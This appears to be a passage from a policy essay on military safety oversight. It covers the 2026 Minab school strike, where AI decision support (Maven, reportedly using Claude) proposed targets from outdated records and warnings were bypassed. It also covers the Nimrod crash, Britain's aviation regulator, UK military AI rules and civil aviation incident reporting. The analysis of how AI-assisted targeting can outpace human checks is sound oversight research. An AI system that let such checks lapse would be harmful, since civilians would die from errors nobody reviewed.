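To use that sign, a military would have to record each cancellation automatically, with the sensor data, the software version and the operator's reason. Crews left to file their own reports would file too few, especially when busy. Cautious operators would also cancel some correct locks, so someone would have to review a sample of cancellations before treating the count as an error rate.

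An actual loss can also draw attention away from a near miss in the same incident. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after the ship's crew mistook it for a missile. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how a second jet narrowly escaped. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports investigators' finding that the officer overseeing the ship's response gave no order to stop firing for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The loss of the jet made an inquiry certain, but if both jets had escaped undamaged, the event would not have met the Pentagon's definition of friendly fire.

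The Patriot close calls of 1991 would not have met it either. The incident repository in the Senate committee's 2026 bill would have covered such near misses, but the existing rules still allow a service not to record them formally.

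## The Minab school strike of 2026 and investigation in wartime

The Pentagon's accident rules are unclear about how to treat a mistaken attack on foreign civilians. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. In a letter of 13 July, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), 25 Democratic senators wrote that if the reported toll was right, the strike would be the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

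People approved this strike, in a campaign that used AI to find and propose targets. There is no public evidence that an autonomous weapon carried out the attack, and a Tomahawk flies to a location that planners have chosen. The case still matters because an autonomous weapon that relied on the same target records could make the same mistake without anyone approving the target.

### The death toll

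Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. Minab's prosecutor gave the lowest figure in April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a clinic worker and an unborn child. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, while the senators used press figures that put the total at no fewer than 175 people, including about 120 children. Some of the variation is probably due to difficulty identifying the dead. In July, Iranian officials said that DNA tests had matched 62 body fragments to 32 pupils.

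The totals come from officials in Iran, a party to the war, but outsiders have checked some of the names. Human Rights Watch (2026) matched names on victim lists to details on body bags and caskets. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths in war, has published the victims' names and ages (Airwars, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*). The prosecutor's count is probably the best available, since it came after the confusion of the first weeks and accounts for everyone by category.

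### An old entry in a database

The school stood beside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. By 2016 a wall separated the two, and satellite pictures from 2017 show a football pitch. Reuters (2026) found that the school had its own website.

American target records still listed the site as a military building. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, the Defense Intelligence Agency maintains a database of potential targets, each with a "basic encyclopedia" number, and various agencies and commands must keep the intelligence on each target up to date. US Central Command reportedly used outdated information from this system to create the strike coordinates.

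Press reports describe at least three missed chances to correct the site's entry in the target database. In 2019 an analyst noted in a software tool that the site seemed to have become a school, but the tool was not connected to the database. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years without updating the database. Shortly before the war, the system displayed warnings that the intelligence on some targets was badly out of date. Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed these warnings, and two sources said they did so for "expediency".

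The evidence that the intelligence was outdated is fairly strong, because the military's preliminary inquiry and several news organisations' sources agree. The claim that warnings were ignored is less certain, because it rests on a few anonymous officials, some of whom may want to blame the commanders. The senators' letter repeats these reports, so it does not corroborate them.

In a letter on the U.S. Senate website, Senator Tim Kaine wrote that staff had continued to revalidate the school as a legitimate target. If each reviewer started from the same database entry, the later reviews added little protection beyond the first.

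Checking the targets properly would have been a big but feasible job. If an analyst needed two hours to compare a target with a recent satellite picture and search for it online, a thousand targets would take 2,000 hours, or ten working days for 25 analysts. Checking only the targets with warnings would take less time. The senators note that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. However, officials told Bloomberg News in September that President Trump had asked for an overwhelming air assault only days before it began, which left less time to compile targets.

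### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, is AI decision support. It takes part in several steps of the targeting chain:

1. Algorithms search satellite pictures, drone video and other data for possible targets.
2. The software combines the results with existing intelligence and displays them on a shared map.
3. It proposes and ranks targets, and can suggest a weapon for each.
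4. Staff check the proposals, and a commander approves or rejects them.
5. After the strike, the software can help staff assess the damage.

According to the technology news site The Decoder, Maven contained Anthropic's AI model Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. It is not publicly known whether the school was among them. Planners might instead have taken the school from an older target list, in which case Maven could have sped up the processing of a bad entry without having chosen it.

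A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though people may have spent much longer on each target because many were working at once and planning had started earlier. A longer list produces more errors even if the checking is just as good. If 1% of targets are wrong and reviewers catch nine in ten of those, an average of 0.1 wrong targets will remain on a list of 100, and one on a list of 1,000. By 11 March, Central Command had hit 5,500 targets, according to a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). At the same rates, five or six of those would have been wrong.

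There are several accounts of what AI had to do with the strike:

- **Officials in March** told The New York Times (2026) that the strike was probably the result of a common kind of human error in war.
- **Officials in September** described "a cascade of preventable failures" to Bloomberg News, including gaps in the intelligence, cuts to civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI.
- **Palantir** says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).
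- **Dario Amodei**, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Next Web reported this in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People failed to update the entry, and others may then have trusted software that displayed it. Palantir's statement could also be true in a narrow sense, because a program can work as designed and still pass on a false record, but the public has no logs to check it against. Amodei's answer points to another problem, separate from Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon. A supplier that does not know whether its model was used in a wrongful strike can hardly look for a fault or warn other users.

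AI could also have helped prevent the strike. Software can compare thousands of targets with recent satellite images, maps and school websites much faster than people, and flag every mismatch. This would have helped only if commanders had acted on the warnings.

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control of decisions made with AI, and that targeting could outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The known facts about Minab support these concerns. Commanders approved the strike, but their approval was a weak safeguard if they relied on an entry that nobody had properly checked.

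### Who investigated

On 11 March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) reported a preliminary finding that American forces had hit the school because of a "targeting error". Four days earlier, Trump had blamed Iran. Two days after the finding became public, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Central Command had appointed a general from outside the command to lead a formal investigation, according to the American radio station WFMD. The general's name has not been made public.

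On 10 March a White House spokesperson said that the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. The general gave Central Command a report in April. On 19 May its head, Admiral Brad Cooper, told legislators that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July the senators asked for the full report, an unclassified version and a plan to prevent similar errors, all within a week. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

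The Minab investigator came from outside Central Command, unlike the officer who led the 1988 inquiry into Flight 655. But the Pentagon published a version of the Flight 655 report that same summer. An outside investigator is less useful if the command under investigation can withhold the findings.

There is also a dispute about a missing intelligence review. After a strike, the military assesses the damage in up to three phases. For the Minab strike, the first two were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, study all the relevant imagery and intelligence. CNN's sources said leaders had not ordered this phase by early July and called this unprecedented for such a notable strike.

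A US official told CNN that the general's investigation was meant to replace the third phase, and that an independent body had to investigate. That concern is reasonable because the agency maintains the database that contained the error. But its analysts could have given the general evidence to assess without deciding who was at fault. CNN's sources suspected another motive. In 2025 a similar review had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director later lost his job, which gives analysts a reason to avoid unwelcome conclusions.

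Because the dead were local civilians, the Pentagon's friendly-fire rules did not require a separate safety investigation. Reuters reported that the Minab inquiry could serve as a basis for discipline, so witnesses had a reason to be guarded.

### What outsiders found

Journalists and researchers established a great deal about what happened on the ground. Several groups identified a Tomahawk in a video of the attack on the naval compound. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks, so American responsibility was very likely. The Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack from videos, human rights reports and interviews, including some with civilians in Iran.

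Forensic Architecture, a research group at the University of London, produced a timeline with Sky News. The timeline puts the first strikes at about 11:22 a.m. and shows Iranian media reporting a hit on a girls' school by 1:47 p.m. The group argues that American forces could have reassessed the target before they struck the area again. If so, monitoring local news might have helped even after the first mistake.

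In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strikes and committed a war crime. It concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building and been reckless about the risk that it was civilian. That finding would support a conviction only in a court that accepts recklessness as enough for a war crime.

None of these investigators could open the target file or see who had dismissed a warning. The public knows about those matters only from leaks. Congress can demand documents, but the 25 senators belonged to the minority party and had to base their questions on press reports.

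### The civilian harm offices

In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response. According to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), the programme called for better planning before attacks, with real-time maps of where civilians were and close analysis of the risks to them. ProPublica reports that specialists in preventing civilian harm were to work within targeting teams. The Pentagon also set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress required by law.

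The department was still building this programme when Hegseth took office. The department began to scrap it in spring 2025, and staff told ProPublica that deep cuts had taken effect by the time of the Minab strike. An inspector general later found that the military no longer had the people, tools or infrastructure to comply with two laws on civilian casualties, including the one that requires the centre.

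Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the past year. Many of them had an interest in defending it, and the false entry for this target survived from 2022 to 2025, while the programme was running. Even so, a specialist whose main job was to look for civilians would have had a better chance of noticing a school than a planner hurrying to complete a list. Just Security argues that Hegseth's cuts, together with the push for faster targeting with AI, created conditions in which such incidents might become permissible. That argument concerns the whole campaign and does not prove that the cuts caused this strike.

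These offices worked inside the Pentagon, so they were not independent, and a defence secretary could dismantle them. But unlike outsiders, they had a chance to object before the missile left the ship.

### The records an investigator would need

An independent investigator could reconstruct most of the decision from the following records. The Pentagon has not said which records survive, so the holders listed are only the likely ones.

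| Record | What it would show | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Target file and its edit history | The age of the imagery, and who last confirmed the entry | Defense Intelligence Agency and the command responsible for the entry |
| The 2019 note and later reviews | Who knew about the school, and whom they told | The agencies that ran the separate tool and did the reviews |
| Warning log | Which warnings appeared, and who bypassed them | Central Command |
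| Maven log | Whether a person or the software proposed the target, and how it ranked | The Pentagon, perhaps with technical help from Palantir |
| AI model's version, input and output | What Claude contributed, if anything | The Pentagon; Palantir and Anthropic may hold little |
| Recording of the approval screen | What the approver could see, including the file's date and any warning | Central Command, if anyone saved it |
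| Opening and approval times | How long each person reviewed the target | Central Command |
| Legal advice and civilian harm estimate | Whether anyone checked for schools nearby | Central Command |
| Launch orders and missile data | The exact aim point, and who gave the order | The Navy and Central Command |
| Damage assessments | When the military realised its mistake | Central Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency |
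| Evidence from the site | Who died, and what hit them | Iranian authorities, families and outside researchers |

The AI model's original output matters because a language model can answer the same question differently the second time. Running Claude again months later would not reliably show what it produced in February, especially if the Pentagon had since installed a newer version.

The time records also need careful interpretation. An approver who opened the file for 15 seconds looks careless, but may have studied the target on paper the week before. An investigator should ask for the same records for every target approved that day. These would show whether 15 seconds was normal and how many other targets had an ignored warning. The number of ignored warnings may be the most urgent thing to find out, because any of those targets still on a list could lead to another strike like this one.

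Storing all this would be much easier than storing data from a munition that destroys its own recorder, because Maven and the target database run on computers that survive the attack. The main risks to the evidence are that nobody turns on the recording or that someone later deletes it.

### The case for secrecy

Secrecy has some justification. The war was still going on, and a full report could reveal how the United States watches Iranian bases, how quickly it notices changes and which sites it plans to hit. Iran could use that knowledge to hide weapons in buildings that American records list as civilian. Officers under suspicion also deserve a fair process before the public learns their names. The official who spoke to CNN said the failures went back years and involved several layers, so the inquiry needed more time.

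These are mostly reasons to withhold details, not the main findings. Iran already knows which building the missile hit and what kind of missile it was. The Pentagon could acknowledge responsibility, state how old the intelligence was and list its corrections without revealing how it collects imagery. It could give Congress the rest in secret, as it does with other classified matters.

In July, Trump told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold its report on the strike until after the November elections. Common Dreams is a campaigning news site, so the claim needs confirmation, but an election would not be a security reason for delay.

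The restriction inside the military is the hardest to defend. CNN's sources said that Central Command had allowed only a handful of officers to see what the witnesses said, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. Those commanders work with secret intelligence every day, and they most needed to know how a school had stayed on the list.

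## The Nimrod crash and Britain's independent military air safety regulator

The Pentagon's test office can criticise a weapon but cannot stop it. Britain has gone further in military flying, where the armed forces answer to a safety regulator that is outside their chain of command and can refuse to approve an aircraft. The Ministry of Defence created the regulator after losing a Nimrod over Afghanistan to a fire that was not caused by enemy action.

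### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod surveillance aircraft, serial number XV230, refuelled in mid-air. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that eleven minutes after refuelling, the crew had warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew put on oxygen masks and turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded before they could land, killing all 14 people on board.

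Investigators had to cut short their work at the crash site because enemy fighters were nearby. Most of the wreckage later disappeared, but troops had already taken photographs and recovered the recording equipment, according to the extract from the official review in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to examine the wider causes. *The Nimrod Review*, published on 28 October 2009, concluded that fuel had most probably escaped during the refuelling and reached a pipe carrying very hot air from the engines. Engineers had created this danger in stages between about 1969 and 1989, by fitting the pipe, extending the hot-air system and then adding permanent equipment for refuelling in flight. Nobody had properly examined how the changes worked together. There had also been a warning in November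 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which landed safely.

### A safety case that missed the danger

The ministry had already paid for a safety case that should have found the problem. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the ministry's Nimrod project team prepared this one between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish", in a passage quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

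BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard that probably destroyed XV230. Haddon-Cave found the company gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The project team then judged the remaining hazards on poor evidence, and QinetiQ supported the result without reading BAE's reports. Most of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

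QinetiQ was separate from both the manufacturer and the project team, but it did not do the checking. An independent signature on a weapon's test report likewise gives little assurance unless the signatory has looked at the raw results.

Haddon-Cave also blamed the ministry's leaders for years of reorganisation and cost-cutting that had drawn attention away from safety. He criticised BAE Systems, QinetiQ and ten named people, from former senior officers to engineers. SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review* quotes him as saying he did so only where it was "necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest". He judged that the people he named had fallen below the standards reasonable for their rank and role at the time. The Patriot inquiries of 2003, by contrast, found faults well beyond the crews but did not identify any official who should have fixed them.

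Naming people can make witnesses less frank, but this risk was smaller because an RAF inquiry had already established most of the technical facts.

The review was not formally fully independent, because it had no statutory powers, used ministry premises and borrowed some ministry staff. Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, nevertheless thought that its conclusions left no doubt about its independence. That seems right in this case, but the review's independence depended on one man's character and on ministers' willingness to publish. Defence Secretary Bob Ainsworth presented the findings to Parliament and apologised again for the mistakes, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review* (2009).

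### The Military Aviation Authority

In December 2009 Ainsworth told MPs that the government would create a military aviation authority, as UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) opened in April 2010. Since 2015 it has been part of the Defence Safety Authority, which also regulates areas such as shipping and explosives. The head of the Defence Safety Authority works under a charter from the defence secretary and can take concerns directly to the secretary. The squadrons that fly the aircraft and the teams that buy them have no authority over the regulator.

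The MAA writes the rules for military flying and audits compliance with them. It assesses the design of each new type of aircraft before it enters service, and approves the organisations that design and maintain military aircraft. It can withhold, limit, suspend or revoke these approvals. A unit or firm that wants an exemption from a rule has to persuade the MAA. By contrast, the US Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the American review of autonomous weapons altogether.

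The Defence Accident Investigation Branch investigates serious accidents. Its investigators originally belonged to the MAA, and moving them out was sensible because a regulator that has approved a faulty aircraft has a reason to overlook its own mistake. The Defence Safety Authority can also convene a formal service inquiry, which aims to prevent a recurrence and does not assign blame, much like the safety half of the two-track American system.

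### Who holds the risk

Duty holders, not the regulator, decide whether a particular flight is safe enough. They are named officers who are personally responsible for keeping risk to life both tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". The second requirement means reducing the risk until the cost of any further reduction would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

| Duty holder | Typical post | What they decide | When they refer a risk upward |
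|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | Head of the RAF, Navy or Army | Whether the service can justify flying the type at all, and how much money and staff to give it | When the service cannot make the risk tolerable, they take it to the defence secretary |
| Operating | Commander of a group of bases or units | How the whole force uses the aircraft, and what limits apply everywhere | When the risk is too serious for them to accept, or the remedy needs money they do not control |
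| Delivery | Commander of one air station | Whether the crews and aircraft on that station can fly safely | When they cannot reduce the risk enough with their own people and equipment |

Suppose this system had existed in 2004 and a station commander had heard about the burst duct. As delivery duty holder, the commander could have stopped in-flight refuelling or grounded the local Nimrods while engineers inspected them. The decision to replace the pipes across the fleet would have gone to the operating duty holder, and perhaps to the head of the RAF. If the RAF had wanted to keep flying because troops in Afghanistan depended on the aircraft, a named person would have had to accept the risk in writing.

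Duty holders depend on information from others, including the manufacturer and the ministry's project team. A duty holder who received BAE's safety case might have been as misled as everyone else. The system therefore also relies on the regulator's audits and on reports from mechanics and crews. The three services share a database of air safety occurrences, including near misses, so a fault found at one base can become known at another.

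### How well it has worked

There is good evidence that the system can stop aircraft from flying. In April 2014 the RAF grounded the gliders it used to train air cadets over concerns about their airworthiness, and many stayed on the ground for years. The rules also apply to drones. The Army's Watchkeeper surveillance drone entered service in 2014, about four years late, partly because proving its airworthiness took longer than planned. Approval did not prevent every failure, and at least five Watchkeepers crashed between 2014 and 2018.

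A known risk can also remain for too long, since making someone responsible for it does not provide the money to fix it. In July 2012 two RAF Tornados collided over the Moray Firth in Scotland, killing three of the four airmen. Neither aircraft had a collision warning system, although people in the ministry had recommended one since the 1990s.

Accident totals are a poor test of whether the reforms made flying safer. If the armed forces averaged one fatal flying accident a year, they would expect five over five years, but about one time in eight they would have two or fewer by chance. A five-year period with only two fatal accidents would look like a great improvement, even though it might only be luck. Changes in aircraft, wars and flying hours also complicate the comparison. Near-miss reports provide more data, but an increase may only mean that people have become more willing to report.

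Some campaigners and retired engineers argue that a regulator inside the ministry is not independent enough. The criticism is reasonable, because the ministry pays for the Defence Safety Authority. The authority's head is usually a senior officer who has spent a career in the organisation they now regulate and may hope for another post there. The regulator and the accident investigators also answer to the same head, whereas Britain's civil aviation regulator and air accident investigators are separate bodies.

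However, being inside the ministry gives the MAA a great deal of access. Its staff can read classified designs and visit operational bases, and they know how squadrons work. On the four questions about independence, the MAA is strong on what it can see and stop, weaker on appointment and pay, and somewhere in between on publication. The ministry publishes many accident reports with secret details removed, but a minister still has influence over what is released.

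The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's civilian workplace safety regulator, is another outside check. It can formally censure the ministry but cannot prosecute it, because government departments are immune from prosecution for workplace safety offences.

### The Lords inquiry into AI weapons

Britain has no equivalent of the MAA for military AI. A House of Lords committee chaired by Lord Lisvane spent most of 2023 examining AI in weapon systems. Charles Ovink of the UN disarmament office told the committee it was unclear whether any proven method existed for testing systems that adapt and behave less predictably (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, 2023). The same test might give different results on different runs, and new data could change the system after deployment.

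Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI was somewhat more reassuring. He said the military was in a way a slow sector, because states had to carry out legal reviews before acquiring such weapons, whereas civilian companies had an incentive to release imperfect products quickly.

The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023. It found that the government's practice had not matched its promise to be "ambitious, safe and responsible". It wanted the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, keep human control throughout a weapon's life, rule AI out of nuclear command, and give Parliament enough information to scrutinise the policy. It also asked for standards for testing these weapons.

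The government replied in February 2024 that it was already taking a cautious approach. It declined to adopt an official definition and preferred to apply the existing law of war rather than negotiate a new treaty. Having no definition has some advantages, because manufacturers cannot redesign a weapon to fall just outside one. But Parliament would struggle to ask how many autonomous weapons the country has if the ministry does not say what counts as one.

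### The policy on dependable AI

The Ministry of Defence's main rules followed in November 2024, in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. They cover military AI from staff-management software to weapons. Unlike the American directive, they include both autonomous systems and decision support.

Each major part of the ministry has to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that projects have suitable checks and clear lines of responsibility. The organisation's board must send an annual statement of AI ethical assurance, with auditable evidence behind it, to one of the ministry's top civil servants. Separately, each use of AI needs a risk rating, which determines who can approve it:

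- **Critical:** the ministry's second permanent secretary, or exceptionally a minister
- **Severe or major:** a senior committee for the whole ministry
- **Moderate or minor:** the organisation's own managers

The rating is based on the risk that would remain if all the safeguards worked as intended, so a project team that is too confident in its safeguards could avoid senior review. For example, if a team assumes that a drone's operators will cancel nearly every mistaken attack, it may rate the drone as moderate. Operators of the Patriot system could also cancel attacks, but they failed to do so in 2003. A reviewer outside the project should check the rating before anyone uses it to choose the approver.

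The testing rules are more demanding than the American ethical tenets. Teams must test AI across the full range of conditions they designed it for, including difficult edge cases, and show that it behaves safely outside that range. After retraining, they must test old abilities as well as new ones. They must keep the data for final checks separate from the training data. They must also assess every mode and level of autonomy, including any that crews seldom use.

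If a system in use behaves outside acceptable limits, the ministry must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. Teams must also ensure "no accountability gap" between humans and machines. However, the ministry's cover note calls the policy in many respects an "aiming point". Organisations that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. For large or risky projects, the policy only recommends an independent ethics check.

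The published rules create no AI regulator and no central system for reporting AI incidents, though references to some internal policies have been removed. The senior officers cannot make up for this. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on their first year, they do not test or certify AI systems, and local managers handle most risks. Their role is closer to checking that a duty-holder system exists than to serving as duty holders.

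By October 2025, 17 organisations had a Responsible AI Senior Officer. One was the Defence Safety Authority, but having an officer makes it responsible only for its own use of AI, not for regulating other organisations' use. The ministry said its work on responsible AI was at a "formative stage". All the officers said in their statements that the main problem was a shortage of qualified people. Some units had appointed working-level officers to report AI incidents, in a similar way to existing accident programmes. The ministry published a summary of the senior officers' statements but not the evidence, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion that oversight was keeping up with the use of AI.

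Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, is harsher. In a Computer Weekly story about new military contracts, it calls the ministry's statements on AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The ministry's promise of "context-appropriate human involvement" sounds as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". But the 2024 policy requires each team to set out, for every agreed use, where humans are involved and who is responsible. An auditor could compare that statement with what crews do, if the ministry let the auditor see it.

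### More AI, and a faster way to buy it

Since then the ministry has been preparing to update its approach. In December 2025 it consulted its AI Ethics Advisory Panel, whose members come from industry, universities and campaign groups. The panel had not met since February, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), and members asked to meet more often. They also said that several AI systems may each influence a small decision before anyone chooses a target, a problem that a single approval cannot solve, and that future doctrine may need a way to trace them all.

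In 2026 the ministry's Defence AI Centre produced a handbook for people who build, use or supply military AI. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook treats risk as something to manage throughout a system's life and indicates what evidence the ministry expects. The 2024 policy was due for review by November 2026.

CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) reports that Britain has had a three-month procurement fast track for software and AI since April 2026. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award. The faster process weakens Boulanin's reassurance about slow military buying. A team that has three months to sign a contract will need to work out its tests and data rights beforehand.

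The government also wants to connect sensors, commanders and weapons through a Digital Targeting Web, with a first version in 2026 and fuller delivery in 2027. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* recommends balancing assurance with operational pace and testing the network at a realistic scale. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) goes further, calling for mandatory testing and more transparency about how the military uses AI. Britain will soon be training military AI on battlefield data from Ukraine (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026), which is valuable but comes from a single war.

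### From aircraft to weapons

Much of the air safety model could apply to autonomous weapons with few changes. A regulator could refuse to approve a munition until its makers had shown how often it attacks the wrong target, and could suspend the approval after a bad update. Named duty holders could decide where troops may use the munition. The ministry is already working with the Defence Maritime Regulator on how to classify and regulate uncrewed vessels, according to *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress* (Allison, 2026).

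For autonomous weapons, the idea of whose life is at risk would have to change. Air safety rules mainly protect crews, passengers and people on the ground who might be hit by a falling aircraft, so removing the crew makes an aircraft look safer. A loitering munition could fly perfectly, never endanger the soldiers who launch it, and still select a school bus as its target. Its safety case would need a separate section on attacks on the wrong targets, with evidence from tests against civilian vehicles and from use in combat.

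Duty holders would also have different incentives, because a risky munition mostly endangers strangers, rather than a station commander's own colleagues as a risky aircraft does. The regulator would therefore need to set or at least approve the limit on wrong attacks, instead of leaving it to the commander. British civilian safety guidance generally treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as the limit for workers and 1 in 10,000 as the limit for the public. A commander cannot work out from these figures how many wrong attacks to accept in a war, when refusing to use a weapon may also lead to deaths.

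Commanders would also need to refer risks upward according to their total across all units. Suppose that a munition attacks the wrong target once in 1,000 flights, and each unit flies it 20 times a month. One unit would expect a wrong attack about every four years, and its commander might reasonably call that rare. A general with ten such units would expect more than two a year. If the army had 50, its head would be accepting about 12 a year, and nobody lower down would have decided to accept that total. A rule that refers a risk upward only when it looks serious within one unit would miss this.

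The regulator would need authority over software such as the Digital Targeting Web as well as the munition. Otherwise it might approve a reliable drone that receives wrong targets from a network nobody has certified. It would also need reports from people outside the armed forces. After XV230 crashed, the crew's families could attend a British inquest, where the coroner said in 2008 that the Nimrod had never been airworthy. The family of a foreign bus driver killed by a British drone would have no such inquest. A weapons regulator could accept reports from relatives, aid workers and journalists, and have the power to compare them with the military's logs.

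## Incident reporting in civil aviation and automated driving

A weapons regulator would depend on reports from people who have reasons to keep quiet. Since 1976, American aviation has encouraged pilots to report by promising them confidentiality and, within limits, freedom from punishment. Companies that test or run driverless cars get no such promise, and since 2021 they have had to report their crashes to the government, which publishes most of what they file.

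### The route of a near miss

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about how low they could fly. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to NASA, which runs the system, it began work on 15 April 1976.

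Suppose that an airline pilot today misreads an altitude at night and flies 500 feet too low towards a hill. An alarm sounds, the pilot climbs, and the passengers notice nothing. A report of this would go through five steps:

1. The pilot describes the event on a form and puts a name and phone number on a separate identification strip. Controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and drone operators can file reports too.
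2. The form goes to NASA, which cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can, pays for the system.
3. Analysts read the report and may call the pilot with questions. NASA employs retired controllers and mechanics for this, along with active and retired pilots.
4. NASA returns the strip to the pilot as proof of filing, and deletes anything that could identify the people involved. FAA's *AC 00-46E*, an earlier edition of the rules, treats the prompt return of the strip as a main safeguard of anonymity.
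5. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. Reports that it has fully processed go into a public database.

NASA receives the reports because the FAA realised that its own enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes it. (AOPA is an American pilots' association.)

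The FAA does not get the pilot's report, but it may still learn about the low flight from radar or a controller, and Air Facts Journal notes that the agency usually has other information about such events. If the FAA brings a case, the pilot can produce the strip. The FAA can still find a violation, but it waives the penalty, according to Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a law firm's guide. To qualify, the pilot must have filed within ten days, broken the rule unintentionally, and had no violations in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with names attached.

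The waiver is valuable because the FAA might learn of the violation anyway, so a pilot who is sure that nobody noticed gains no legal benefit from filing. Similarly, a drone operator whose weapon keeps no log has little to gain by admitting that the weapon nearly attacked an ambulance. Automatic recording would therefore make voluntary reporting more attractive.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. According to NASA's newsletter *CALLBACK*, the monthly figure now generally exceeds 10,000 and the total since 1976 is over 2.3 million. As with Britain's near-miss reports, the growth may reflect only a greater willingness to report.

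Reading so many reports takes staff. When Linda Connell directed the system, InvestigateWest reported that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report within three days but fully processed only 20%. Connell said the system's funding had been flat since 1997. A military that promised to read its crews' reports and then left most of them unread would probably soon receive fewer.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

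Near-miss data can also go unused. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reviewed earlier flights there and found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner were within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of those cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The data existed before the collision, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had left the helicopter route in place.

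The NTSB could criticise the FAA for this because it is independent of both the FAA and the Department of Transportation, from which Congress separated it in the 1970s. The president nominates its five members for fixed terms and the Senate confirms them. The board cannot write safety rules or punish anyone, but it makes recommendations that the Department of Transportation must answer in writing within 90 days. Fixed terms do not always protect members from dismissal. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, before Brown's term ended.

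Airliners carry two crash-resistant recorders, one for flight data and one for cockpit sound. The NTSB can take both, along with the wreckage, and examine them in its own laboratory. It publishes relevant parts of the cockpit conversation as a transcript but keeps the audio private.

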